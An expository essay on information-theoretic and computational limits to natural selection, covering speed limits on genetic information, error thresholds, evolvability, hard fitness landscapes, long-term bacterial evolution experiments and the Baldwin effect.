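Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit that he first published in 1995. He measures information in bodies and behaviour instead of DNA. A species gains one bit if half its members have blue eyes and half have brown, and later all have blue. It also gains one bit if the spread of its members' weights shrinks from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5. If couples have n children on average, the species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is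 one bit for four children and three bits for sixteen.

All of a species' traits share this total, so any one part of the body, such as the brain, typically gains only a small fraction of a bit. Worden claimed that the limit holds for sexual as well as asexual species, although he accepted that his argument was not a rigorous proof.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a row of G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles in each generation and only the fitter half survives. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains up to about one good site per generation, which fits the older limits. If each child instead receives a mixture of two parents' genes (recombination), the gain is of the order of √G good sites per generation.

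The number of good sites in a random genome varies like the number of heads in G tosses of a coin, with an average of G/2 and a standard deviation of √G/2. The fitter half of such a population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the whole. Removing the other half therefore raises the average by

0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G.

For a genome of 100 million sites, that is 4,000 more good sites in a single generation.

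An asexual population starting from random genomes could make the same first jump but could not keep repeating it. Survivors copy their genomes whole, so variation shrinks, and soon the whole population descends from the single best genome. Recombination reshuffles the sites and restores much of the variation. If it restored all the variation, in a population large enough not to lose good variants by chance, nearly all 100 million sites would reach the good state in about 20,000 generations. Changing the 50 million bad sites one after another, at 2,000 generations each, would take 100 billion generations.

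Removing half the population is a choice worth only one bit, yet it could improve 4,000 sites. The computer engineer Wei Dai explained how in the comments on Yudkowsky (2007), *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post about these limits. In his example, a student has to answer 100 true-or-false questions and knows none of the answers. A friend who has seen the answer key can send her one bit. If the friend sends the answer to one question, the student's expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If the friend instead tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time, her expected score rises to about 54. The gain of four is MacKay's 0.4√G with G = 100.

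The student has gained a little information about every question, and likewise the 4,000 extra good sites make each site only very slightly more likely to be good than bad. Measured by how far the genome has moved from random, this gain is about 0.46 bits, so the first generation stays within a limit of one bit. But the measure grows with the square of the number of extra good sites. If recombination keeps restoring the variation, the second generation adds about 1.4 bits and the third 2.3, and the average over 20,000 generations is about 5,000 bits per generation. The old limit therefore fails in MacKay's model even under a stricter definition of information than his.

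Worden replies that no real organism resembles the model. A protein works only if its chain of building blocks folds correctly, and folding does not depend on a sum of independent contributions from each base. Many of a cell's chemical reactions form chains or cycles in which every step needs its own enzyme, so one missing enzyme can stop the whole process. An eye or a brain also needs many details to fit together. He concludes that fitness is more like a product than a sum, since a single zero term makes the whole product zero.

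The argument about proteins is strong, but the one about products proves less than Worden thinks. If no term is close to zero, ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, and MacKay's model uses only the order. MacKay also claimed only that small changes to an existing genome have roughly additive effects. Genetic studies of people support this for many traits, which depend on many variants with tiny effects. The guppies bred for larger brains responded within two generations, probably because their population already contained such variants. MacKay's model describes the reshuffling of existing variation reasonably well, but it is a poor description of how a population evolves a new enzyme or sense organ.

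In Worden's own example, a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design evolves in ten stages, each of which adds four bits and raises fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes 1,300, at 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could think of no way for sex to speed this up, but he assumed that each stage starts only when the one before it has spread. That assumption holds if each improvement is useless without the one before. If the improvements are useful separately, they can spread at the same time in different families, and recombination can then bring them together. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strongly genes interact, which can't be settled with either model.

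Worden also applies his limit to the brain. Animals with brains have had perhaps 100 million generations, and if brains gained a tenth of a bit in each, the design of any animal's brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain has been expanding rapidly for only about two million years, less than 1% of the time brains have existed. He concludes that at most a few per cent of its design is new, and that humans have more of the same circuits as other primates, not different ones. Similarly, language must have reused existing abilities.

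Worden then rejects the theory, supported by the linguist Noam Chomsky and others, that one recent genetic event made grammar possible. He calculates that the chance of 24 bits of suitable design arising at once, in a population of about 8,000, is one in 2,048. But that is the chance in a single generation. Over 200,000 years, or about 8,000 generations, the same arithmetic predicts that the event would happen about four times. His argument that language reused older abilities may still be right, but this calculation does not support it.

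### Keeping information against copying errors

A genome also loses information through mutation, so there is a limit to how much selection can maintain, however long it has had to accumulate it. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a version of this limit in 1971 for the first self-copying molecules. Suppose the best sequence has L sites and each site has a chance μ of a copying error. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − μ)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−μL). If the best sequence makes σ times as many copies as its competitors, it persists only if σe^(−μL) is greater than 1, or

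L < ln σ / μ.

If the best sequence has a twofold advantage and copying makes one error per 100 sites, selection can maintain a sequence of at most about 69 sites. At the modern mammalian rate of about one error per 100 million bases, the limit is about 69 million. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, the best sequence disappears even though selection still favours it, because imperfect copies replace it faster than it can reproduce.

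Eigen's formula describes molecules that copy themselves without recombination. In 2008 the computer scientist Chris Watkins analysed breeding as a communication channel. The breeder sends information to the genome by choosing which animals reproduce, and mutation is the noise. The channel's capacity, the most information that can get through, limits how complex an adaptation selection can maintain. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) reports his main results. Without recombination, a population of N individuals with error rate μ cannot keep more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however many of its members selection removes. With recombination and plentiful mutation, the amount it can keep for a given amount of selection grows with 1/μ². Halving the error rate therefore quadruples the information, compared with doubling it in Eigen's formula.

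### The 25-megabyte estimate

In a blog post, Yudkowsky combined the limit on gaining information with the limit on keeping it to calculate a figure for the whole human genome. His argument had four steps.

He began with Worden's measure of selection. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection keeps one in eight, which is three bits. For mammals he estimated about one bit per generation, because selection does not pick out the fittest perfectly.

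The next result was a rule known as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one. Slightly harmful mutations therefore cause as many deaths as very harmful ones in the long run, and protecting an unimportant gene takes as much selection as protecting a vital one.

The third step used the error rate, one per 100 million bases per generation. A genome with more than 100 million meaningful bases would pick up more than one harmful mutation each time it was copied. Yudkowsky thought one bit of selection could not remove mutations that quickly. Finally, he calculated that 100 million bases, at two bits each, hold 25 megabytes, and concluded that everything meaningful in human DNA had to fit into that.

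He inferred that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk is junk, and that the brain's core learning algorithms must also fit into 25 megabytes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that, if the argument was right, computers might surpass billions of years of evolution more easily than expected, or 25 megabytes might be "enough for pretty much anything".

Yudkowsky then wrote a program to check his reasoning. Each simulated couple had four children, recombination was random, and the fitter half of the population survived. At a mutation rate where he had expected the population to maintain 10 bits, it maintained 20. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster, with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites, and tried a range of mutation rates (μ). The number of sites that stayed good scaled with 1/μ², not 1/μ. At an error rate of 0.5% per site, about 947 of the 1,000 stayed good. Another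 commenter, Tom McCabe, removed sex from the program. The population then kept about a third as much information, and the amount scaled with 1/μ, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

The mistake was in the second step. According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, even if every mutation causes one death, one death can remove many mutations. Suppose the average individual carries m harmful mutations. With random mating, the standard deviation between individuals is about √m. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by about 0.8√m. The average stabilizes when this reduction equals the number of new mutations per individual.

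If every base in the human genome mattered and selection removed half of each generation, new mutations, about 60 in each child, would build up until the average person carried about 6,000. Selection would then remove about 0.8 × √6,000, or 62, mutations per person each generation, roughly balancing the new ones. Those 6,000 mutations would be about one in a million of the 6.2 billion bases in a person's two copies of the genome, so under these assumptions selection could keep the entire genome meaningful. Real selection is much less exact, so the calculation doesn't show that the whole genome is meaningful, only that the mutation rate alone doesn't rule it out.

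The estimate also fails a test that Aaronson suggested at the time, looking for an organism with more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Humans appear to be one, since Peck and Waxman start from 49 megabytes of preserved sequence, about twice Yudkowsky's maximum.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought that species gain on the order of one bit per generation, because that rate fits the slow pace of evolution. He also still thought that most species reached some limit on complexity long ago, as the biologist George Williams had argued in 1966. Those views may be correct, but the calculation no longer supports them. Without it, the only firm upper limit on the information in the inherited part of a human mind is the capacity of the genome, about 775 megabytes.

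### A bound from population size and variation in fitness

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that covers both MacKay's model and the older ones. They imagine the same population evolving many times, with and without selection. Without selection, mutation and chance produce a wide range of outcomes. Selection makes some of these outcomes more likely. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured in bits, is the information that selection has accumulated. This definition applies to the make-up of a population, to genomes and to traits. The population always contains at least as much of this information as a typical genome, and the genome at least as much as the traits it produces.

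They also define a cost, C, which measures how unequal the members of a population are in expected offspring. If everyone has the same fitness, C is zero. If half the population produces all the next generation, with equal shares, C is one bit. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. The bound is

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents.

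The new bound depends on population size because the next generation needs kN parents, and selection can contribute at most C bits through the choice of each one. Kimura and Worden had limited the gain for the whole population to roughly C bits, so the new bound is higher by a factor of about N.

Their stricter limits describe very strong selection. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a good variant and selection allows only that individual to breed. The variant takes over in one generation, a gain of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. But C is also 6.6 bits, because every choice of a parent repeated the same information. Weak selection makes the variant only slightly more likely to take over, and it spreads mostly by chance. Weak selection gains less information, but it can gain up to N bits for each unit of C.

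To show how weak selection adds up, Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites, each of which affected fitness by 1%. At any one site, the better variant was present about two-thirds of the time, compared with half without selection. Together the sites held 88 bits of information about the trait they controlled, and the cost of selection was 0.0012 bits per generation. Selection might be hard to notice at a single site, but it moved the trait far from what chance would produce.

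For an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a population could fill 10% of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in the environment may have reversed earlier gains. Genes also interfere with one another. In the simulations, very strong selection removed so much useful variation that recombination stopped helping. Nobody has yet proved an equally general bound on how much information a population can maintain despite mutation.

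McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection*, approached the problem through learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how well a program can learn from experience. They compared an evolving population to a learner that divides its bets among several options and moves its money towards the ones that have paid off. In learning theory, the learner's regret is the gap between what it earns and what the best option would have earned.

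A short calculation shows why the comparison works for a population without mutation or recombination. If one lineage starts as a share p₀ of the population and multiplies by some factor, the whole population must multiply by at least p₀ times that factor, because it includes the lineage. The population can therefore never fall more than log₂(1/p₀) doublings behind one made up entirely of that lineage from the start. For a lineage that starts as one in 20,000, this limit is about 14 doublings. The limit is Haldane's cost, but the argument also works when the environment keeps changing. McGee and colleagues found that experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* violated Kimura's simpler relation between cost and information but stayed within the team's own bounds.

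Peck and Waxman measure how much information an organism embodies, regardless of how fast it evolved. They imagine ranking every possible organism by its fitness in a given place. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would do at least as well as the organism under study, it embodies about 1,000 bits, and they prove that this estimate is accurate to within four bits. In Kauffman's model, the genome of five million bases stops on a local peak after 17 substitutions. Counting the sites that selection preserves gives ten million bits. But the population has only found a genome fitter than its 15 million neighbours, and about one random genome in 15 million would do as well, so Peck and Waxman's measure gives roughly 24 bits.

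The calculations give very different limits for the 280,000 generations since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees:

| Calculation | Main assumptions | Limit per generation | Limit over 280,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane (1957) | Separate deaths for each substitution; 10% selective deaths | 1/300 of a substitution | About 930 substitutions |
| Kimura | Separate deaths for each substitution; a cost of 0.199 | 0.29 bits | 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) |
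| Worden | Four children per couple | 1 bit | 280,000 bits (35 kilobytes) |
| MacKay (1999) | Additive fitness; 100 million sites; full reshuffling | 4,000 good sites at first | Nearly all 100 million sites, after about 20,000 generations |
| Hledík and colleagues | 10,000 effective individuals; C of 0.03 | 600 bits | 170 million bits (21 megabytes) |

Haldane's calculation for a single gene is still correct under the conditions he assumed. The limits of Kimura and Worden are reasonable for asexual populations but are not general limits for sexual species. Hledík and colleagues proved a bound, but it is so loose that the rate in human ancestors was probably far below it. The real rate could lie anywhere in a wide range, so these calculations cannot show that selection had too little time to produce the human brain. They also do not establish which designs selection can find at all, which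 depends on the shape of the fitness landscape.

### Bits and intelligence

None of these limits can be converted into a limit on how fast intelligence can improve. Bits of genetic information measure how unlikely an outcome would be without selection, and equally unlikely outcomes can differ greatly in their effect on the mind. Selection on the immune system or the gut adds bits to the genome without making anyone better at reasoning. Even in the brain, making cells divide for a few more days might take very little information and enlarge the whole cortex, while precisely adjusting one reflex might take more.

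In Worden's example, a species gains one bit when the spread of its members' weights halves, even if their average weight stays the same. Halving the spread of their memory scores would also gain one bit, though the average forager would remember no more than before. Raising the average takes few bits. For a trait that follows a bell curve, moving the whole population up by one standard deviation takes 0.72 bits, and moving it up by four takes 11.5. Even a limit of one bit per generation would allow the larger shift in a dozen generations if all the selection acted on that trait and the necessary genetic variation existed.

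A limit on how fast a trait can change is more useful here. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2023) relates the speed of change in any measurable trait to the variation in fitness. When selection alone is at work, the trait's average changes each generation by the standard deviation of the trait, times the standard deviation of relative fitness, times the correlation between the two. If the standard deviation of relative fitness were 0.3, its correlation with memory scores were 0.1, and children inherited their parents' scores exactly, the average score would rise by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in about 800 years. Real inheritance is partial, so the change would be slower. The calculation also requires a measurement of how strongly memory affects the number of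 children people have, which cannot be derived from a count of bits in the genome.

A count of bits also leaves out what an animal learns. A small inherited change that lets an animal learn from others can give it knowledge that no genome holds. The value of that change depends on how much there is to learn, which can grow while the genome stays the same.

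## How far selection can climb: landscapes and computational limits

The designs that selection can reach depend on the fitness landscape, a concept the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. The computer scientist Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, quotes Wright's view that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". But higher peaks may lie beyond valleys of lower fitness, and selection opposes every step down. Wright wanted to know how a species could keep finding its way to higher peaks. Computer scientists have since questioned his assumption that the nearest peak is easy to reach.

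### Ways across a valley

In the earlier example, a much better memory requires both a larger brain and a longer childhood, and either change alone reduces the number of offspring. Wright's own solution was genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is. He pictured a species divided into small, partly separate groups. The larger brain might spread by chance in one group, even though it reduced the number of offspring. Selection would then favour the longer childhood, and migrants would carry the combination to the other groups.

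Drift can cross only shallow fitness valleys. By Kimura's formula, a new variant that lowers fitness by 1% has about one chance in 300 of taking over a group of 50 people. If it lowers fitness by 5%, the chance is about one in 200,000. In a population of 10,000, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰ even for a variant that lowers fitness by only 1%.

A population may also be able to go around the valley. Mutations that don't affect fitness can bring it to a genotype from which another mutation raises fitness. Kaznatcheev shows how a third gene can open a route on which every step raises fitness. Suppose a variant makes grandparents more willing to feed children. With that extra food, a larger brain might raise fitness, and then a longer childhood might too. If the larger brain and longer childhood together do better without the grandparents' help, selection can then remove the first variant,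 leaving the population on the far side of the valley.

Changes in the environment can have a similar effect, since a few centuries of plentiful food might turn the valley into a slope. Organisms also reuse parts that evolved for something else, as birds did with feathers that had probably kept their ancestors warm. All these routes still require each intermediate form to survive and reproduce. David Deutsch argues that human thought is free of this restriction.

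A landscape with many peaks does not necessarily trap a population on a low one. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou and colleagues measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of one bacterial gene in the presence of an antibiotic. They found 514 peaks, but also many uphill paths to the highest ones. The variants differed at only nine DNA bases, so the result may not hold for whole genomes.

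### What can evolve in a feasible time

Even if a path exists, selection may not find it in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) set out to define which mechanisms can evolve without astronomical numbers of organisms or generations. He treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning.

Suppose a species inherits a rule for deciding which fruit to eat, and fruits differ in n properties, each either present or absent. Every combination of properties has a best response, and Valiant calls the full set of these responses the ideal function. The rule's performance is the share of fruits it judges correctly minus the share it judges wrongly, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0.

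In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule, and each variant meets a limited sample of fruits. If some variants do noticeably better than the current rule, one of them replaces it. If none does, a variant that performs about as well as the current rule replaces it, which allows neutral steps. A class of functions is evolvable if this process almost always comes as close to perfect performance as required, from any starting rule and for any ideal function in the class. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations must also stay feasible, which Valiant defines as growing no faster than a polynomial, such as n², in the number of properties and the precision required. For n = 100 properties, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

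Two possible ideal functions show what this definition includes and excludes. Suppose fruit varies in three properties (red, soft and large), giving eight equally common kinds. In one world, fruit is safe only if it has all three properties. In the other, it is safe if it has an odd number of them (a parity function). The table shows how many of the eight kinds a rule would judge correctly in each world if it had the right form but considered only some of the properties.

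| Properties in the rule | Correct if "all three" is the truth | Correct if "an odd number" is the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Red | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Red and soft | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Red, soft and large | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In the first world, each added property improves the rule, so selection can improve it step by step. Valiant proves that selection can find any rule of this form when all combinations are equally common. It needs about n² variants and a number of generations that grows only slightly faster than n.

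In the second world, a partial solution does no better than guessing, even if it is two-thirds complete. A rule that ignores size, for example, gives the same answer for a large fruit and an otherwise identical small one, and only one of those answers is right.

Rules of some other form can do a little better than chance at parity, but that advantage almost disappears as the number of properties grows. For any rule, the squares of its performances against all 2ⁿ possible parity functions add up to 1. With 100 properties, a candidate can therefore achieve a performance of 0.01 or more against at most 10,000 of the 10³⁰ parity functions that might be the ideal one. Selection would have nothing to favour without an astronomical number of variants or experiences.

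A learner who tastes fruits one at a time and remembers each result can solve the same problem easily. A fruit that is red but neither soft nor large is safe only if redness counts, so with three properties, three such tastings are enough to learn the rule. With 100 properties, each tasting gives one equation, and slightly more than 100 random tastings usually determine the whole rule. Selection can't use these separate results, because it depends only on the total effect of an animal's choices on its number of offspring, and that total doesn't show which fruit did the harm.

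In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that limited feedback is exactly what separates evolution from other learning in Valiant's model. As *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* describes the result, the evolvable classes are those that a learner can master when its only information is how well each hypothesis it proposes performs. One direction of the proof is simple, because such a learner could imitate an evolving population by asking for the performance of every variant. The other, stronger direction is that for any learner of this kind, some system of mutations would make selection carry out the same procedure. Real DNA may not mutate in the way this requires.

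The theorem about parity covers every possible subset of the properties, most of them large. If only two of 100 properties mattered, a large population could try all 4,950 pairs. A parity function of three properties could also evolve in stages if the two-property version were useful for some other purpose. This kind of reuse is central to Valiant's account, in which simple mechanisms evolve first and their outputs then serve as inputs to the next layer. Circuits of any complexity can build up this way as long as each layer is beneficial by itself. If he is right, organisms should consist of many small modules and lack mechanisms like large parity functions.

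That prediction is hard to check because biologists do not know the ideal function for any real gene network. Even simulations are recent. In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) describe the framework as largely untested empirically and run a genetic algorithm on six classes of function, including parity.

### Peaks that are too far away

Selection stalls on parity because the landscape is almost flat. Kaznatcheev studied landscapes where there is always a fitter neighbour until the population reaches a peak, and asked how long the climb could take.

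An uphill path to a fitness peak can take far more mutations than the shortest route. Suppose three genes each have two variants, written 0 and 1, and fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each step changes one gene, and the path visits all eight genotypes, even though the peak, 100, is only one mutation from the start. With 30 genes, a path of this type takes more than a billion steps. The example shows only that some uphill paths are long, because a population that always took the best available mutation would go from 000 to 100 in one step.

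Kaznatcheev adapts a proof about optimisation algorithms to show that a population on a landscape with a single peak can take far more than n steps to reach it, even if a path of at most n uphill steps leads there from every genotype. If the population takes whichever uphill mutation comes first, the expected number of steps can grow exponentially with the cube root of n.

In a third kind of landscape, every uphill path from some genotypes is exponentially long. In Kauffman's model, this can happen once the effect of each gene depends on two others. The climb then takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of genes and c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, chosen only for illustration, 1,000 genes would require about 10³⁰ steps. Peck and Waxman calculated 17 substitutions for a highly interconnected genome, but that is an average over random landscapes and does not rule out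 extreme cases.

This result covers only populations that climb one mutation at a time. A second result covers any evolutionary process that a computer could simulate efficiently, including sex, drift and mutations that change many genes at once, but unlike the first, it depends on an unproven assumption. It concerns a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial local search", in which it is easy to score a candidate and to find a better neighbour if there is one. Kaznatcheev proves that finding a local peak in Kauffman's model is as hard as any problem in this class. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve all of these problems, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no evolutionary process of this kind can reach a local peak in a feasible time on every landscape in Kauffman's model.

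Kaznatcheev developed the argument in a 2019 paper in the journal *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares the hard landscapes to a maze. It also points out that they make open-ended evolution possible, because a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving.

On a hard landscape, a species would not have had time to reach even a local optimum, though biologists often assume it has. Kaznatcheev suggests that biologists should speak of organisms as "adapting to" their surroundings instead of "adapted for" them. Hard landscapes also weaken the reasoning behind Bostrom and Sandberg's test, which treats the absence of a simple improvement as a sign of a hidden drawback. During a long climb, some simple improvements are always missing because earlier substitutions have only recently made them useful.

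The argument's weakness is that it concerns the worst case. It proves that hard landscapes exist within a standard model, but not that any real species lives on one. Real environments also change, often long before a slow climb could finish, and that alone might keep a species from its optimum.

### Fifty thousand generations in a flask

A long experiment in constant conditions can at least show whether improvement stops. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. Each day, researchers move a sample of every population to a fresh flask with the same limited supply of sugar. They freeze samples at intervals, so they can thaw the ancestor and let it compete against its descendants. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates in that competition.

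Michael Wiser and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. One rises towards a ceiling. The other has the form

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ,

where w is relative fitness, t is the number of generations, and a and b are positive constants. It keeps rising without limit, though more and more slowly. The curve without a ceiling fitted better. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted later fitness better, while the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement.

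By 50,000 generations, average fitness was about 1.7 times that of the ancestor. The fitted exponent a is about 0.1, so once t is large, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by only about 1.25. The populations would need about 450,000 more generations to increase their fitness by another 25%.

In 2015 Lenski's group added 10,000 generations and more than 1,100 competitions to the data, and the curve with no upper limit again fitted better. This is good evidence that bacteria can keep improving for a very long time in a constant environment, and it counts against the assumption that a species quickly settles on a peak.

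It is weaker evidence for Kaznatcheev's explanation. A finite genome has finitely many variants, so fitness must have a maximum and the fitted curve cannot continue forever. The slow gains might come from an exponentially long path, or from an ordinary path with many small improvements. Small improvements take longer to spread, and in an asexual population they compete with one another. Kaznatcheev acknowledges that the bacteria might also be crossing small valleys between measurements, moving from one easily reached peak to the next.

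### Can organisms become more complex than their environment?

Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, claims that organisms cannot exceed the complexity of their selective environment. If so, even unlimited time would not let selection pass that limit. He compares selection to the demon that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined sorting fast molecules from slow ones. The order the demon can create is limited by the distinctions it can make.

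Krakauer measures an organism's complexity by the information its genome shares with the environment:

C = H(genome) + H(environment) − H(genome and environment together).

H measures uncertainty in bits. If the environment has eight equally likely states that favor different genomes, H(environment) is log₂ 8, or three bits, and C cannot exceed that. This limit can explain why some organisms become simpler. When a host reliably supplies an enzyme, a virus no longer needs its own gene for it and tends to lose the gene.

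Selection also has to eliminate 999 of 1,000 variants to pick the best one, a gain of only about ten bits. Krakauer argues that learning avoids this loss because an individual can discard 999 false hypotheses and survive. He shows that standard models of imitation, learning from rewards and statistical inference follow the same equation as selection, in which an option spreads when it does better than average. He concludes that learned behaviour cannot be more complex than the reward signal, just as the results of selection cannot be more complex than the environment.

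The principle is sound for what it measures, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It limits the information a genome can contain about its surroundings, but not how intricate a body or behaviour can be, since a few rules of growth can produce a brain with 100 trillion synapses.

A species' environment also includes its own members and whatever they build. Krakauer describes a bird whose nest favours a new trait, which leads to a different nest, which favours another trait. This process could raise complexity without limit, though he calls that idea speculative. Wallace's foragers are a similar case, since each improvement in memory gave the others cleverer competitors. In the 2010s, Go programs surpassed the best human players by playing only against themselves, with the result of each game as their only reward. Each improvement gave the program a stronger opponent, and the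 results of millions of games carried far more information than the result of one.

### Which limits apply to engineers

Fitness valleys are mainly a problem for evolution. An engineer can build a prototype that does not work yet, or work out on paper that two changes will succeed together. A computer search that accepts only improvements gets stuck in the same way a population does, but its designer can restart it elsewhere or let it accept a temporary loss.

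Selection is also an inefficient way to find out which variant is better, because it has to act on each result immediately. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 individuals of two types, one twice as fit as the other. It compared the spread of the fitter type with the confidence of a statistical learner that watched births and deaths. The learner could choose the most informative mixture of the two types before each step, and it identified the fitter type several times faster than selection did, although its confidence fluctuated more. Natural selection cannot keep the population at the most informative mixture because it replaces the less fit type as it goes.

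Parity presents the same obstacle to anyone who receives only a total score, such as a company that adjusts a recipe according to monthly sales or a programmer who runs an evolutionary algorithm. Examining individual cases can remove the obstacle, but only if the method uses their details. Ordinary gradient training, which averages over many examples, has much the same trouble with large parity functions.

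Long climbs are sometimes avoidable too. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs a landscape from a chain of small groups of variables, each connected only to the next. From one starting point, every uphill path is exponentially long. Known algorithms can still find the landscape's highest peak efficiently by working along the chain and recording the best result so far for each setting of the few variables that connect one group to the next. This method requires knowing which variables interact, so someone who improves a system by trial and error, without knowing how it works inside, cannot use it.

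If the assumption about PLS is correct, then on some other landscapes every efficient method fails, including any that an AI might use. Faster hardware helps little. If the work doubles with each added gene, for example, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more genes in the same time.

Dividing the work between evolution and thought does not make a hard problem easy either. Some psychologists propose that people cope with hard decisions by using shortcuts that evolution gave them. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* reports proofs that, for several theories of this type, no algorithm can reliably find suitable shortcuts with feasible resources, so the difficulty moves from the individual's lifetime to the species' history.

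Limits on information apply just as widely. Valiant lists one obstacle to all learning as a mechanism that is too complex for the number of experiences available to shape it. An AI cannot learn more about the world from its data than the data contain, though it can gather more data, run experiments and work out consequences nobody has noticed.

The hardness results apply to methods that must succeed on every problem of a given kind. They do not show that designing a better mind is one of the hard cases. An engineer also rarely needs a perfect design, or even one that no small change could improve. Lenski's bacteria, for example, became 70% fitter, and as far as anyone can tell they did so without reaching a peak.

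## Knowledge that grows without genes: Baldwin, Campbell, Popper and Deutsch

An animal that learns can solve problems on which selection makes no progress, as the parity example showed, but its genes do not record what it learned. In the 1890s several scientists worked out how learning could still change the course of evolution. Later writers described thought itself as a kind of selection that takes minutes and eliminates only ideas. David Deutsch largely accepts that description but holds that explanations can do things no gene can, and he draws a conclusion from this about how people could build a thinking machine.

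### Baldwin's "new factor"

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin gave the best-known account of how learning affects evolution in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896). The palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan independently proposed much the same idea that year.

Suppose a nut can feed foragers through the dry season, but opening it takes a long series of movements that must be learned. Foragers who manage to learn them have more children, so any genes that helped them learn become more common. Learning still takes time and food, so a mutation that makes one of the movements come naturally spreads too, since its carriers learn faster. After many generations, children may need hardly any practice. Ordinary selection is enough to produce this result without practice ever altering a gene, even though the children seem to have inherited a skill their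 ancestors acquired, as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's older theory would predict.

The contemporary *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin* welcomes the point that a trait may appear first as an individual adaptation and only later as a hereditary one. But it objects that the mechanism is not new, because if the ability to adapt is itself an inborn variation, chance variation and natural selection still explain the whole process. That is correct, but learning can change the fitness landscape by changing which genotypes are fit. For ninety years, it seems, nobody calculated how large this effect could be.

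### One right answer in a million

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates evolution on a fitness landscape chosen to be as hard as possible. Each animal has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations (about 1.05 million) benefits the animal, and a network with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none.

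Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three variants. One variant builds the connection, another leaves it out, and the third installs a switch that the animal can set for itself. In the starting population of 1,000, about half the genes are switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. Every animal then has 1,000 learning trials. On each trial it sets its switches at random, and if it hits on the good network it keeps those settings for life. Its expected number of offspring is proportional to

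1 + 19n/1,000,

where n is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. An animal born with the good network scores 20, one that finds it halfway through life scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1.

Without the switches, the simulated population never solved the problem. Each newborn has about one chance in a million of having all 20 genes right, and near misses leave no more offspring than any other wrong combination. An animal that did have all 20 right would rarely pass on the full set. If its mate has ten genes wrong, and a child takes each gene from either parent at random, the child has one chance in 1,024 of getting all 20 right.

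With the switches, about three of the first 1,000 animals have no wrong gene. If one of them has ten right genes and ten switches, it has a 62% chance of finding the right one of 1,024 possible settings within its 1,000 trials. An animal with more right genes and fewer switches finds the right setting sooner and has more offspring. The single spike of fitness now has a slope around it, which the population climbs after producing far fewer than a million animals.

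Learning in this model is random guessing. The first generation alone can make up to a million guesses, about as many as there are combinations, though most are made by animals that cannot succeed because they have a wrong gene. Learning helps because one animal can make 1,000 guesses in its life. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that one learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism.

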